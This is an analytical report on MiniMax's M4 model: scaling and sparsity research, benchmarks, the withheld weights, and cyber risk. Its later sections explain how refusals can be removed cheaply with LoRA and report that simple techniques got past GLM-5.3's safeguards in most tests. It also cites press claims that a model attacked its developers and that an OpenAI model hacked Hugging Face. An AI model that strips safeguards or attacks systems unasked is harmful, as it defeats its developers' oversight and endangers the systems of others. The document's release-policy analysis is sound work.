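*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, treats independent compounding, in which each step adds its own separate chance of failure, as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It cites evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage of a run and that runs show detectable warning signs before they fail. It concludes that agents tend either to do fine or to go badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

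Agents can also correct mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. Coding agents do roughly this when they run tests and fix what fails, although repairs take time and tokens, and some mistakes can't be undone.

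It isn't even obvious what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent's own work. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The reliability of those two actions mattered much more than the average over all 98. According to the same paper, repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80. The number of steps then depends partly on how good the agent is, but the formula treats it as fixed by the task.

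### An experiment on size and long execution

Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models really carry out long tasks more reliably. To separate execution from knowledge and planning, they gave the models both:

1. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter English words.
2. In each turn, the researchers named one word.
3. The model looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

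They tried this with Qwen3 models of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models then kept the total correct for many more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink within this range. Majority voting over several attempts did not reproduce the gain.

The task was still surprisingly hard. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant success rate of about 95% per turn would fall that quickly, so a nearly perfect first turn did not reliably predict performance on later ones.

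One cause was the model's own mistakes. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse when the history contained more errors, and making them larger did not fix this. Kimi K2, with just over a trillion parameters, was almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but got worse as the researchers added errors.

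Training to reason did fix the problem, at least in this task. Qwen3's "thinking" models, which learned through RL to reason in writing before they answer, were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they worked out each turn without referring back to their previous answers.

Another test is even harder to reconcile with a trillion-parameter threshold. The researchers gave models many words at once and found the largest number each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, neither Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, nor the smaller DeepSeek-V3 could manage more than six. Training and written reasoning raised the limit to more than 100 in DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and of the same size.

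Adding numbers is much simpler than repairing a program. Sinha and colleagues say that success at addition is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, and their scoring gave no credit for corrected mistakes. The seven Qwen and Gemma models were dense, so total and active parameters rose together, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

### Agents on more realistic tasks

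Size also helps small agents that plan and use tools. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, where an agent must plan a trip that meets a list of constraints. After reinforcement learning (RL), the larger models did better under every reward scheme tested. Under one scheme, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 percentage points, but the gain varied by scheme. The paper takes this as evidence that RL unlocks abilities the base model already has, which would mean that size and RL complement each other.

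*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) concludes that scaling base models alone is not enough for long tasks. In more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models across four domains, planning and memory failures, such as choosing a bad subplan or losing track of earlier information, came to dominate as tasks got longer.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the sizes of these models, so the study could not isolate the effect of size. A larger model might also plan better. The finding that a fixed error rate per step poorly describes how agents fail is better supported, since the mix of errors changes with the length of the task.

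*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) disputes the idea that agents need trillions of parameters. Its agent, Agents-A1, has 35 billion parameters and, according to the paper, performs like models with a trillion. The researchers trained it on long records of search, scientific research, engineering and other agent work, and connected it to outside knowledge and tools. They say large models store knowledge and patterns of tool use in their parameters, while a smaller model can learn to search, act and check its results step by step. An agent with a search engine doesn't have to remember every fact, though it still has to know what to look for.

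A model from outside that project provides similar evidence. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models, reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. That was one point behind a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 1.7 trillion parameters, more than 60 times as many. But the index combines several kinds of test, so a similar overall score doesn't show that the smaller model was as good at long tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B also appears to be dense, which would mean it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, more than M3 uses.

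### Total or active parameters?

Researchers can vary an MoE model's total and active parameters separately, because adding experts without using more of them per token raises only the total.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) did so for pretraining in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They defined sparsity, *S*, as the share of experts that a token does not use. By this measure, M2 and M3 are both 96.9% sparse and M4 is 99.0% sparse. The researchers trained models of different sparsity with the same amount of computation and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Sparser models had lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones, so the same computation could train it on more tokens.

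They summarise the results in a formula equivalent to this one:

$$L = e + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c\,u^{-\lambda} + d\,u^{-\delta} N^{-\gamma}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the total number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *u* = 1 − *S* the share of experts that a token uses. The researchers chose values for the other letters to fit their results. In this formula, loss changes smoothly with *N*, so there is no size at which a model suddenly improves. With a fixed training budget, adding parameters eventually stops helping because the model is trained on too few tokens to use its capacity.

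Two papers from 2026 support the main result. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* fits the same form of formula to new training runs and again finds that greater sparsity lowers the achievable loss at all five computing budgets it tests. *Slicing and Dicing* finds that MoE models improve mainly because they have more total parameters, though its experiments include models with only 50 million active and at most 930 million total parameters.

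These results favour M4's design, but they come from much smaller training runs. One of the main compute budgets in Abnar and colleagues' experiments is 10<sup>20</sup> operations. M4's pretraining would have taken about 80,000 times as many if MiniMax used 20 trillion tokens.

Models that predict text equally well can also differ in how well they complete tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted scores on world knowledge and language understanding regardless of sparsity, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. The researchers suspect that the sparser models did too little computation per token. Written reasoning may make up for some of this by letting a model do more computation before it answers. In the researchers' experiments, it helped MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

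*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) examined this difference more closely in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained families of small MoE models, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 in use per token, on the same 125 billion tokens.

More experts kept helping on trivia and common-sense questions, but on school mathematics problems they helped only up to a point, after which scores fell even though the models were still getting better at predicting text. Among models with the same loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. Separate models trained mostly on Python code followed a similar pattern, with denser models writing correct programs more often than sparser ones once the active count was large enough.

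The researchers then tried two ways to remove the decline at high sparsity. They trained the models further with RL on mathematics problems, and separately took each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at every question. Both methods raised scores overall, but neither removed the decline. This is the best evidence that RL can't simply repair an unsuitable base model. Its relevance to M4 is uncertain, because training a small model on school mathematics is very different from a long RL run on agent tasks.

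Nakamura and colleagues also found that reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter. MiniMax has not disclosed M4's token count, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports 29.2 trillion for M2, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | 29.2 trillion | 127 |
| M4, if it used as many as M2 | 29.2 trillion | 11 |
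| M4, at the 20-token optimum | 55 trillion | 20 |

Taken literally, the rule implies that M2 is too small for its data and M4 too large, and that the best size for 29.2 trillion tokens is about 1.5 trillion parameters. That is the closest any of these studies comes to supporting the analysts' number. But it extrapolates more than 200-fold from a result at 125 billion tokens, and the researchers expect that more data could favour sparser models, even for reasoning. The best size under the rule also depends on the amount of data, so a developer with half as many tokens would want a model half the size.

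These studies suggest that more stored parameters mostly give an agent more knowledge, such as how an obscure software library behaves, while reasoning depends more on computation per token and on training. Real agent tasks need both knowledge and reasoning. None of the three studies that separate total from active parameters in detail tested long agent runs.

### MiniMax's case for small activations

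MiniMax's earlier work on M2, a model with fewer than 250 billion parameters, is a good counterexample to the July claim. In its paper on the M2 series, the company stated the principle that "mini activations can unleash maximum real-world intelligence" and attributed most of M2's practical ability to training on agent tasks.

The first outside results supported MiniMax. *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that M2 scored highest of any open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index at the time and was particularly good at using tools. DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower despite having almost three times as many total parameters and nearly four times as many active ones.

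The company then improved the series without enlarging it. MiniMax reports that M2.7 scored 56.2 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests software repairs; 57.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0; and 77.8 on BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching. Artificial Analysis (2026) put M2.7 level with Zhipu's GLM-5 on its index at the time. Running all the index's tests cost $176 with M2.7 and $547 with GLM-5.

Some of this came from M2.7 working longer on each task. It wrote about 87 million tokens during the tests, 55% more than M2.5. A small model can partly make up for its size by reasoning for longer, and at M2.7's prices the extra tokens were still cheap. M2.7 did worse than M2.5 on one test of tool use.

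Raschka points to another cause, unrelated to size. MiniMax's software keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context while it uses tools. When the company removed that reasoning, performance fell, most of all in deep web searches and software engineering. During a long task, this reasoning includes partial conclusions and rejected ideas that the model would otherwise have to work out again.

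MiniMax also let M2.7 improve an internal programming tool on its own for 100 rounds, and reports a 30% gain on its in-house tests. Raschka cautions that the paper doesn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce this result. But whatever the size of the gain, if M2.7 completed 100 rounds without intervention, a trillion parameters can't be necessary for what Reuters called "multi-step operations without human intervention".

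A more sensible version of the claim is that the hardest current agent tasks need very large models. M2.7's results are only weak evidence against this version, because the tests have become much harder. M3, with nearly twice as many parameters as M2.7, scored only 2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. MiniMax has also changed its emphasis, arguing in its launch post for M4 that larger models can solve more complex, frontier-level problems.

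### M3, M3.1 Flash and M4 on one index

MiniMax's three latest language models provide a rough test of that argument, because M3 and M3.1 Flash are the same size and M4 is much larger. Artificial Analysis has tested all three on version 5 of its Intelligence Index:

| | M3 | M3.1 Flash | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 428 billion | 428 billion | 2,740 billion |
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 23 billion | 66 billion |
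| Intelligence Index | 19 | 29 | 47 |
| Average cost per task | $1.29 | $0.49 | $1.74 |

Artificial Analysis tested M3.1 Flash on version 5.0.1, which includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, while M4's score is from version 5.0.2, which includes Terminal-Bench 4.1. M3 scored 19 on both versions, so the change probably matters little for this comparison.

M3.1 Flash scored ten points higher than M3 on the index without adding parameters. This gain is more than a third of the gap between M3 and M4 and broadly supports MiniMax's claim that M3.1 Flash was a generational leap in agent tasks, although the index also measures other abilities.

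The two models differ in more than their training. 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026) reports that MiniMax replaced full attention with sparse attention in the first three layers, moved the routed experts to four-bit numbers, and stored part of the KV cache at lower precision. These changes make the model cheaper to run and are more likely to reduce its quality than to improve it. The gain therefore probably came from better training, which may have contributed slightly more than ten points.

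There are two reasons not to expect such gains every time. Yan Junjie himself described M3 as poor work, so M3.1 Flash may have gained much of its lead by avoiding mistakes that a better-run project would not have made. MiniMax was also developing its much larger model at the time. If it used early versions of that model to write or select training data for M3.1 Flash, the smaller model benefited indirectly from the larger one's size. MiniMax does not appear to have said whether it did.

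M4 is another 18 points ahead. Its lead over M3 is largest on long command-line tasks, where IT之家 reports a rise from 2% to 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and from under 1% to 43% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

The compounding formula can explain such jumps without assuming a threshold between 428 billion and 2.74 trillion parameters. If every task had 50 steps, M3's 2% would mean success on 92.5% of steps and M4's 56% success on 98.8%. The error rate per step would have fallen from about 7.5% to 1.2%, a little over sixfold. That is a large improvement, but several ordinary advances together could produce it, and a model halfway between the two in reliability per step would score between 2% and 56%.

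M4 also does more work on each task. Artificial Analysis reports that it generated 143 million tokens during the index tests, compared with 105 million for M3. M4 uses 2.9 times as many parameters per token, so its total output took about 3.9 times as much arithmetic, excluding attention. Some of its lead may therefore come from this extra computation rather than from the knowledge stored in its additional experts.

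### Can size be separated from training?

Not with the models MiniMax has released. The ten points between M3 and M3.1 Flash and the 18 between M3.1 Flash and M4 are not the separate contributions of training and size, because M4 also had newer training. Setting out the scores by size and training makes the gaps visible:

| | M3's training | M3.1 Flash's training | M4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
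| 428 billion total, 23 billion active | 19 | 29 | – |
| 2,740 billion total, 66 billion active | – | – | 47 |

The most important missing result is the empty cell in the first row, the score of a model of M3's size after M4's training. If that score were 45, the extra 2.3 trillion parameters would have added almost nothing. If it were 30, they would account for most of M4's lead over M3.1 Flash. Even then, part of the benefit could depend on both size and training, for example if a larger model learns more from the same RL task. The TravelPlanner results make this plausible.

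The effect of RL is even harder to isolate, because M4's training differs from M3.1 Flash's in more than the amount of RL. MiniMax also changed the attention, trained 28 specialists and may have used different pretraining data. To isolate the effect, MiniMax would have to publish M4's scores from just before and just after the RL stage.

Nobody can separate the effects of M4's total and active parameters either, because both increased. Comparisons with other companies' models don't settle the question, since differences in training are evidently large enough to hide whatever effect the parameter counts have. M4 beats Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro on FrontierCode with fewer active parameters than either, but loses to Kimi on Terminal-Bench. GLM-5.4 also beats both on FrontierCode with far fewer total parameters, though its repeated layers make it use more computation than its size suggests.

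The next useful evidence may come from M4.1. Ryan Lee of MiniMax says the company has found a way to scale up RL further for that model. If M4.1 has the same size and pretraining as M4, its score will give a cleaner measure of what additional RL can do for a model with trillions of parameters. The score won't show how well a smaller model would have done with the same training.

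## Can anyone download the weights, and what is holding them back?

Nobody could download M4's weights as of 6 December 2026, three days after its launch. MiniMax had published neither the weights nor a licence, and it had not set a release date. It has promised to publish the weights once its own staff and outside evaluators have tested the model's safety, and it hopes the testing will take only weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). 爱范儿 reported more firmly that M4 would become open source in a few weeks. But the timeline in TechNode's report is for finishing the evaluations, and M4 could do badly in them.

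*MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's 7 December summary of a South China Morning Post story, attributes the delay to fears that encryption could be broken. The original story's web address suggests that MiniMax's head of AI safety also thinks restricted, closed-source AI may be needed. It is unclear whether MiniMax has pushed back its timetable or whether "delay" refers to the wait it announced at launch.

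### How long other developers took

M4's weights are not late by the standards of similar models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

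| Model | Announced | Weights | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 1 June | 15 June | 14 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 26 or 27 July | 10 or 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Planned for late August | 14 days planned |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 19 October | 23 October | 4 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Early November | 11 days planned |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December | None by 6 December | – |

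If MiniMax took as long as it did with M3, M4's weights would appear on 17 December.

MiniMax also has a commercial reason to wait. Until it publishes the weights, no other company can host M4 at a lower price, and MiniMax is losing money. When M2.7 launched in March without weights, ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* argued that Chinese companies were changing strategy: they had used free models to attract developers and now wanted to earn money from them. MiniMax later published M2.7's weights, so the article was wrong about that model, but the motive it described is real. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed.

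MiniMax has since published the weights of M3, M3.1 Flash and the video model H3, which suggests that it will keep its promise. A wait of a few weeks would fit either safety testing or commercial caution. If the wait lasted months and MiniMax published no evaluation results, commercial caution would become the more likely explanation.

### What the licence could allow

It is hard to predict M4's licence from MiniMax's earlier ones. The AI Bench lists M2.7 under a licence that bans commercial use. MiniMax's Hugging Face page for M3 gives a download command and links to a licence file, but doesn't set out the terms. A business has to read that file to find out whether it may sell a service built on M3.

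A ban on commercial use would restrict M4 more than it restricts M2.7, because most users of such a large model would depend on hosting companies, which the ban would keep out. Universities and public laboratories with their own clusters would benefit most from the weights.

Moonshot chose a middle course for Kimi K3, which is about the same size as M4. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that K3's licence permits use, modification and distribution, but large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry its branding. Neither condition applies to purely internal use. With a similar licence, MiniMax could let companies run M4 for their own staff and still negotiate terms with hosts that might undercut its prices.

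### The restrictions on the public version

SecurityLab reports that MiniMax limited some of M4's cyber abilities before launching it to customers because testing showed how dangerous they were. The company will give a full "cyber edition" only to vetted research institutions, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), a cryptocurrency site's summary of other press reports.

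SecurityLab goes much further in its headline, claiming that M4 attacked its own developers. A headline can't establish that, and the article opens with the narrower claim about dangerous abilities. The difference matters for a release decision because a model that breaks into a system at a tester's request has shown only that it can, while anyone who downloads a model that attacks systems unasked would have to guard against that tendency. "Attacked" could also describe anything from an agent cheating in a sandbox to a real intrusion.

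### The November code-breaking study

The concern about encryption stems from *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, a paper dated 20 November that MiniMax published two weeks before M4's launch. It describes how an unreleased model called MIM looked for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes.

Many of these schemes came from competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. Researchers submit designs, others try to break them, and NIST turns the best into standards. CryptanalysisBench, a test by researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere, collects entries from four of these competitions. MIM worked on the part that contains 135 publicly reviewed designs with no known practical attack. MiniMax gives these examples of its results:

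| Scheme | Competition | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | SHA-3 | Collisions | 0.045 seconds |
| Blender-256 | SHA-3 | Collisions | 0.36 to 2.3 seconds |
| LOCKER | Post-quantum | Recovered the shared secret | 2 seconds |
| ROLLO-I-128 | Post-quantum | Recovered a working secret key | About 6 seconds |
| DRS | Post-quantum | Forged signatures | 0.1 to 0.8 seconds |

The first two are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, which lets a forger swap one for the other. The post-quantum schemes are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The times cover only the finished attack, not the computing MIM needed to find it.

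The DRS result relied on a mistake in the official code, not in the design. MIM found more than a dozen such mistakes that nobody had reported. They are less alarming than design flaws because a programmer can correct them.

MIM also worked on the TII McEliece challenge, a public contest to break instances of a long-established encryption scheme. It recovered 94 private keys, 55 of them for instances with no published solution, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). At best, it ran 43,400 times as fast as existing programs.

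None of this breaks the encryption that protects banks and messages. TechNode says the study covers research designs, old competition entries and challenge-sized problems, and doesn't establish an attack on AES, RSA or SHA-256. None of the five schemes in the table became a standard. Some may have gone unbroken for years mainly because experts stopped studying them after they lost their competitions.

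That explanation is weaker for ROLLO, which reached the second round of its competition. CoinLab also reports attacks on COLM, one of the winners of another cryptographic competition, CAESAR. MIM can evidently find flaws that expert reviewers missed. The worry is that it or a successor might find flaws in newer schemes that people are starting to rely on. According to CoinLab, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography the same week M4 launched. The standards for post-quantum cryptography have had far less scrutiny than RSA.

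Outsiders can check the attacks by running MiniMax's published code, but not how much of the work MIM did alone. MiniMax says the findings came primarily from the model and that its research team organised and verified them. That account doesn't include how many attempts failed or how often people guided MIM.

### Is MIM a version of M4?

MIM is probably an M4 model, but not the version that customers can use. According to AIAIAI.FYI, MiniMax's safety head said that an M4 model broke several algorithms submitted to NIST. This account closely matches the November study. The dates also fit, since MiniMax called MIM its "latest" internal model 13 days before it launched M4.

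CoinLab treats them as separate models. M4 is on sale, while MIM has no public weights or API, and researchers must apply by email for access. The two accounts are compatible if MIM is the version of M4 from before MiniMax reduced its abilities, or one of the specialists that MiniMax trained while developing M4. Neither possibility is certain, because the November study doesn't identify MIM as M4 and the safety head's remark comes only from a summary of a newspaper story.

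How risky a release would be depends on how MIM relates to M4. If MIM is M4 without the restrictions, someone who downloaded M4 and managed to remove them might get a model that breaks ciphers. If MIM is a specialist model with its own training, much of its skill may never have been in M4.

### Why weights are harder to control than an API

MiniMax already lets anyone with an account use M4, but releasing the weights carries a further risk. When a company runs a model on its own machines, it can watch for misuse and respond. If someone finds a trick that makes M4 help with an attack, MiniMax can block the trick, close the account or switch off the feature. It can do none of these things once people have downloaded the weights and copied them to other sites, so a mistake in the safety evaluation would be permanent.

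Some protections also exist only on the server. Developers often place separate filters in front of a model to screen requests and answers, and these are not part of the weights. How much of M4's restriction would survive a release therefore depends on how MiniMax imposed it:

- A filter on the server would disappear completely.
- If MiniMax trained M4 to refuse, the refusals would be in the weights, but users could train them away.
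- If MiniMax kept certain material out of the training, users would have to teach the model what it never learned, which is harder.

Moonshot took the last route with K3.1 Pro. ChinaTechNews reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This can only partly work, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one.

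Training away refusals is cheap because the model already has the ability and only has to stop withholding it. The usual method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a grid of *m* by *n* parameters, the correction is the product of two thin grids with *r*(*m* + *n*) parameters between them, where *r* is a small number such as 16. By the estimate in "How is M4 built?", the grid that computes the queries in each of M4's layers measures 7,168 by 32,768. Its correction would need

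$$16 \times (7168 + 32768) = 638{,}976$$

parameters, or 0.3% of the grid's 235 million. Corrections for this grid in all 68 layers would fit in a file of about 87 megabytes, at two bytes per parameter. The full model takes up some 1,370 gigabytes at four bits. Only one group would have to do the retraining, and it could then share a file small enough to send to everyone who had M4.

GLM-5.3 shows that a short safety review may achieve little. In September, after Zhipu had released the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits if customers distrust open models. They also compared a model that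 anyone can run independently with one that stays behind its developer's defences, but that is the difference a developer has to consider before publishing weights.

Forkast, a news site, describes a test in which models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while leading American models got to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

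One success in ten is weak evidence about K3's success rate, which could plausibly be under 1% or over 40%. Even a low rate would not be very reassuring, because failed attempts cost little. If 1% of the tokens were output, an attempt of that length would cost between $8 and $82 at M4's prices, depending on how much of the input came from the cache, so ten attempts would cost at most about $820. However, a simulated network may be easier to attack than one whose owners are watching it.

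### The case for publishing

爱范儿 argues that open weights are commercially useful because a company that wants a model to master its private data needs to retrain it, often with RL. It says further training can improve small open models only so much, and the developers of the strongest closed models don't release their weights. M4 would give companies a very large model to adapt as they like. But that freedom also lets people remove the model's safeguards, since a criminal could train M4 to stop refusing requests with the same tools a bank would use to train it on loan records.

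Running a model locally also protects data. In July, TechNode (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logs from the attack with a leading American commercial model, but the model's safety mechanisms blocked them because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the investigation without sending passwords or other sensitive data to anyone.

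This is a strong example of defensive use, but because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, it supports having some capable open model available more than releasing M4 in particular. MiniMax could also argue that its cyber edition will serve defenders without reaching attackers. But a victim of an attack needs help within hours, and approval may take longer. Approval also favours well-known institutions. Moonshot points out that open models let more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

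Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on timing. Fasano and colleagues describe how Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic wanted them to repair systems before attackers had a comparable model. By this reasoning, even a temporary delay to M4's weights has some value if defenders have access to the full version and use the time. A few weeks is long enough to repair a web service, but old hospital equipment takes longer.

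Outside researchers could inspect M4 far more thoroughly with the weights than through an API. They could check MiniMax's claims about the model's size and attention design, look for hidden behaviour, and test whether the cyber restrictions hold up under retraining. The last test would be more useful before a release than after. MiniMax could get much of the benefit of outside inspection by giving the third-party evaluators the weights and permission to try to undo its safeguards.

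M4's size offers some protection, but mostly against individuals. As Forkast points out, K3's abilities are open to anyone with the computing power to host it. Sixteen Nvidia H200s could hold M4 at four bits per parameter. At the $2.07 per chip-hour that MiniMax paid for the older H800 in 2025, they would cost about $800 a day. Even at several times that price, an organised criminal group could afford them, and a government certainly could. Cloud companies might notice what a customer was doing, but they can't see what happens on privately owned machines.

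The barrier would also fall over time. A developer with M4's weights can see the probability it gives to every possible token, which is ideal for distilling it into a smaller model. Models that run on a single server could then have some of M4's abilities.

The best argument for releasing the public version is that attackers can already download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so the release should be judged by how much M4 would add to what they can do. MiniMax has deliberately weakened the public version in the area that causes the most concern. If independent tests confirmed that it was no better at attacks than GLM-5.3, even after determined attempts to retrain it, withholding it would protect very little.

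### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December, the day M4 launched, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy, which set out for the first time when it would not release a model's weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over an AI system. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area, so a high score on general benchmarks doesn't decide whether it releases the weights.

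The policy doesn't apply to MiniMax, but M4 is a useful test of it. The last column of the table applies the levels to M4's cyber abilities. It treats GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in that area, based on a September finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Level | Ability in one risk area | Condition for releasing weights | M4 would be here if |
|---|---|---|---|
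| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation | it is weaker than GLM-5.3 |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and committee approval | it matches or beats GLM-5.3 |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Documented safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" | it matches the best closed models |

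The public version of M4 probably belongs in L1 or L2. It is well behind the best closed models at coding, which makes L3 unlikely, although general coding scores are only a rough guide to cyber ability. The full cyber edition would be harder to place. It might reach L3 if it can do what MIM did and DeepSeek counts breaking ciphers as part of cyberattacks. M4 would also need a level in each of the other three areas.

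DeepSeek's policy requires testing the model without server-side safeguards, because downloaders could run it that way. Under that policy, the public M4 would be rated like the full edition if MiniMax's restrictions turned out to be mostly filters on its servers. Press accounts of the policy don't mention tests on retrained models. Omitting such tests would be a serious gap, since retraining is one of the main ways developers lose control of open weights.

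The levels are also relative. If Zhipu released a stronger open-weight model next month, M4 could drop from L2 to L1 without changing. This makes sense if the only question is what one more release adds, but it also means that each release makes the next one easier to justify, and a careless developer can weaken the standard for everyone else. Only the red lines are fixed. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the red lines follow a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that considers where a model runs, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do.

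刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that an internal DeepSeek ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or above. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to, whereas MiniMax has promised third-party evaluation. But DeepSeek's policy specifies what happens after a bad result, while MiniMax's promise, as TechNode reports it, covers only the order of events.

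观察者网 noticed that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. Some developers had read it as a sign that DeepSeek would stop releasing weights, although the company reaffirms its commitment to releasing them at the start of the document. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or taken the document down to revise it. It has not explained the removal, so it is unclear whether the three levels are in force.

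### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Forkast reports, in its account of Kimi K3, that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has signalled possible sanctions. Depending on their terms, sanctions could keep American companies from using M4 even after a release, whatever MiniMax's licence allowed.

An American company that builds on a Chinese model also risks losing access to it, and open weights reduce that risk. MiniMax could cut off an API customer overnight, but a company that had downloaded M4 could keep using it and would lose only future versions. The downloaded weights could still contain hidden behaviour that someone trained into them, which is hard to detect even with full access.

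Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both to encourage open source and to keep AI secure and controllable, and hasn't decided how to balance the two. Xi Jinping called for both in a July speech, but many observers took his call to encourage open source as full support for open weights.

China has since shown signs of tightening control. In October, it proposed export rules that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews. The rules were still a draft, open for public comment. Forkast reports that the Ministry of Commerce has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to model weights.

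Anyone in the world can download a file from Hugging Face, so the Chinese authorities could treat publishing weights there as an export. If they did, MiniMax might need permission to release a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, and weakening M4's cyber abilities would make permission easier to get. There is no evidence that the authorities have intervened over M4.
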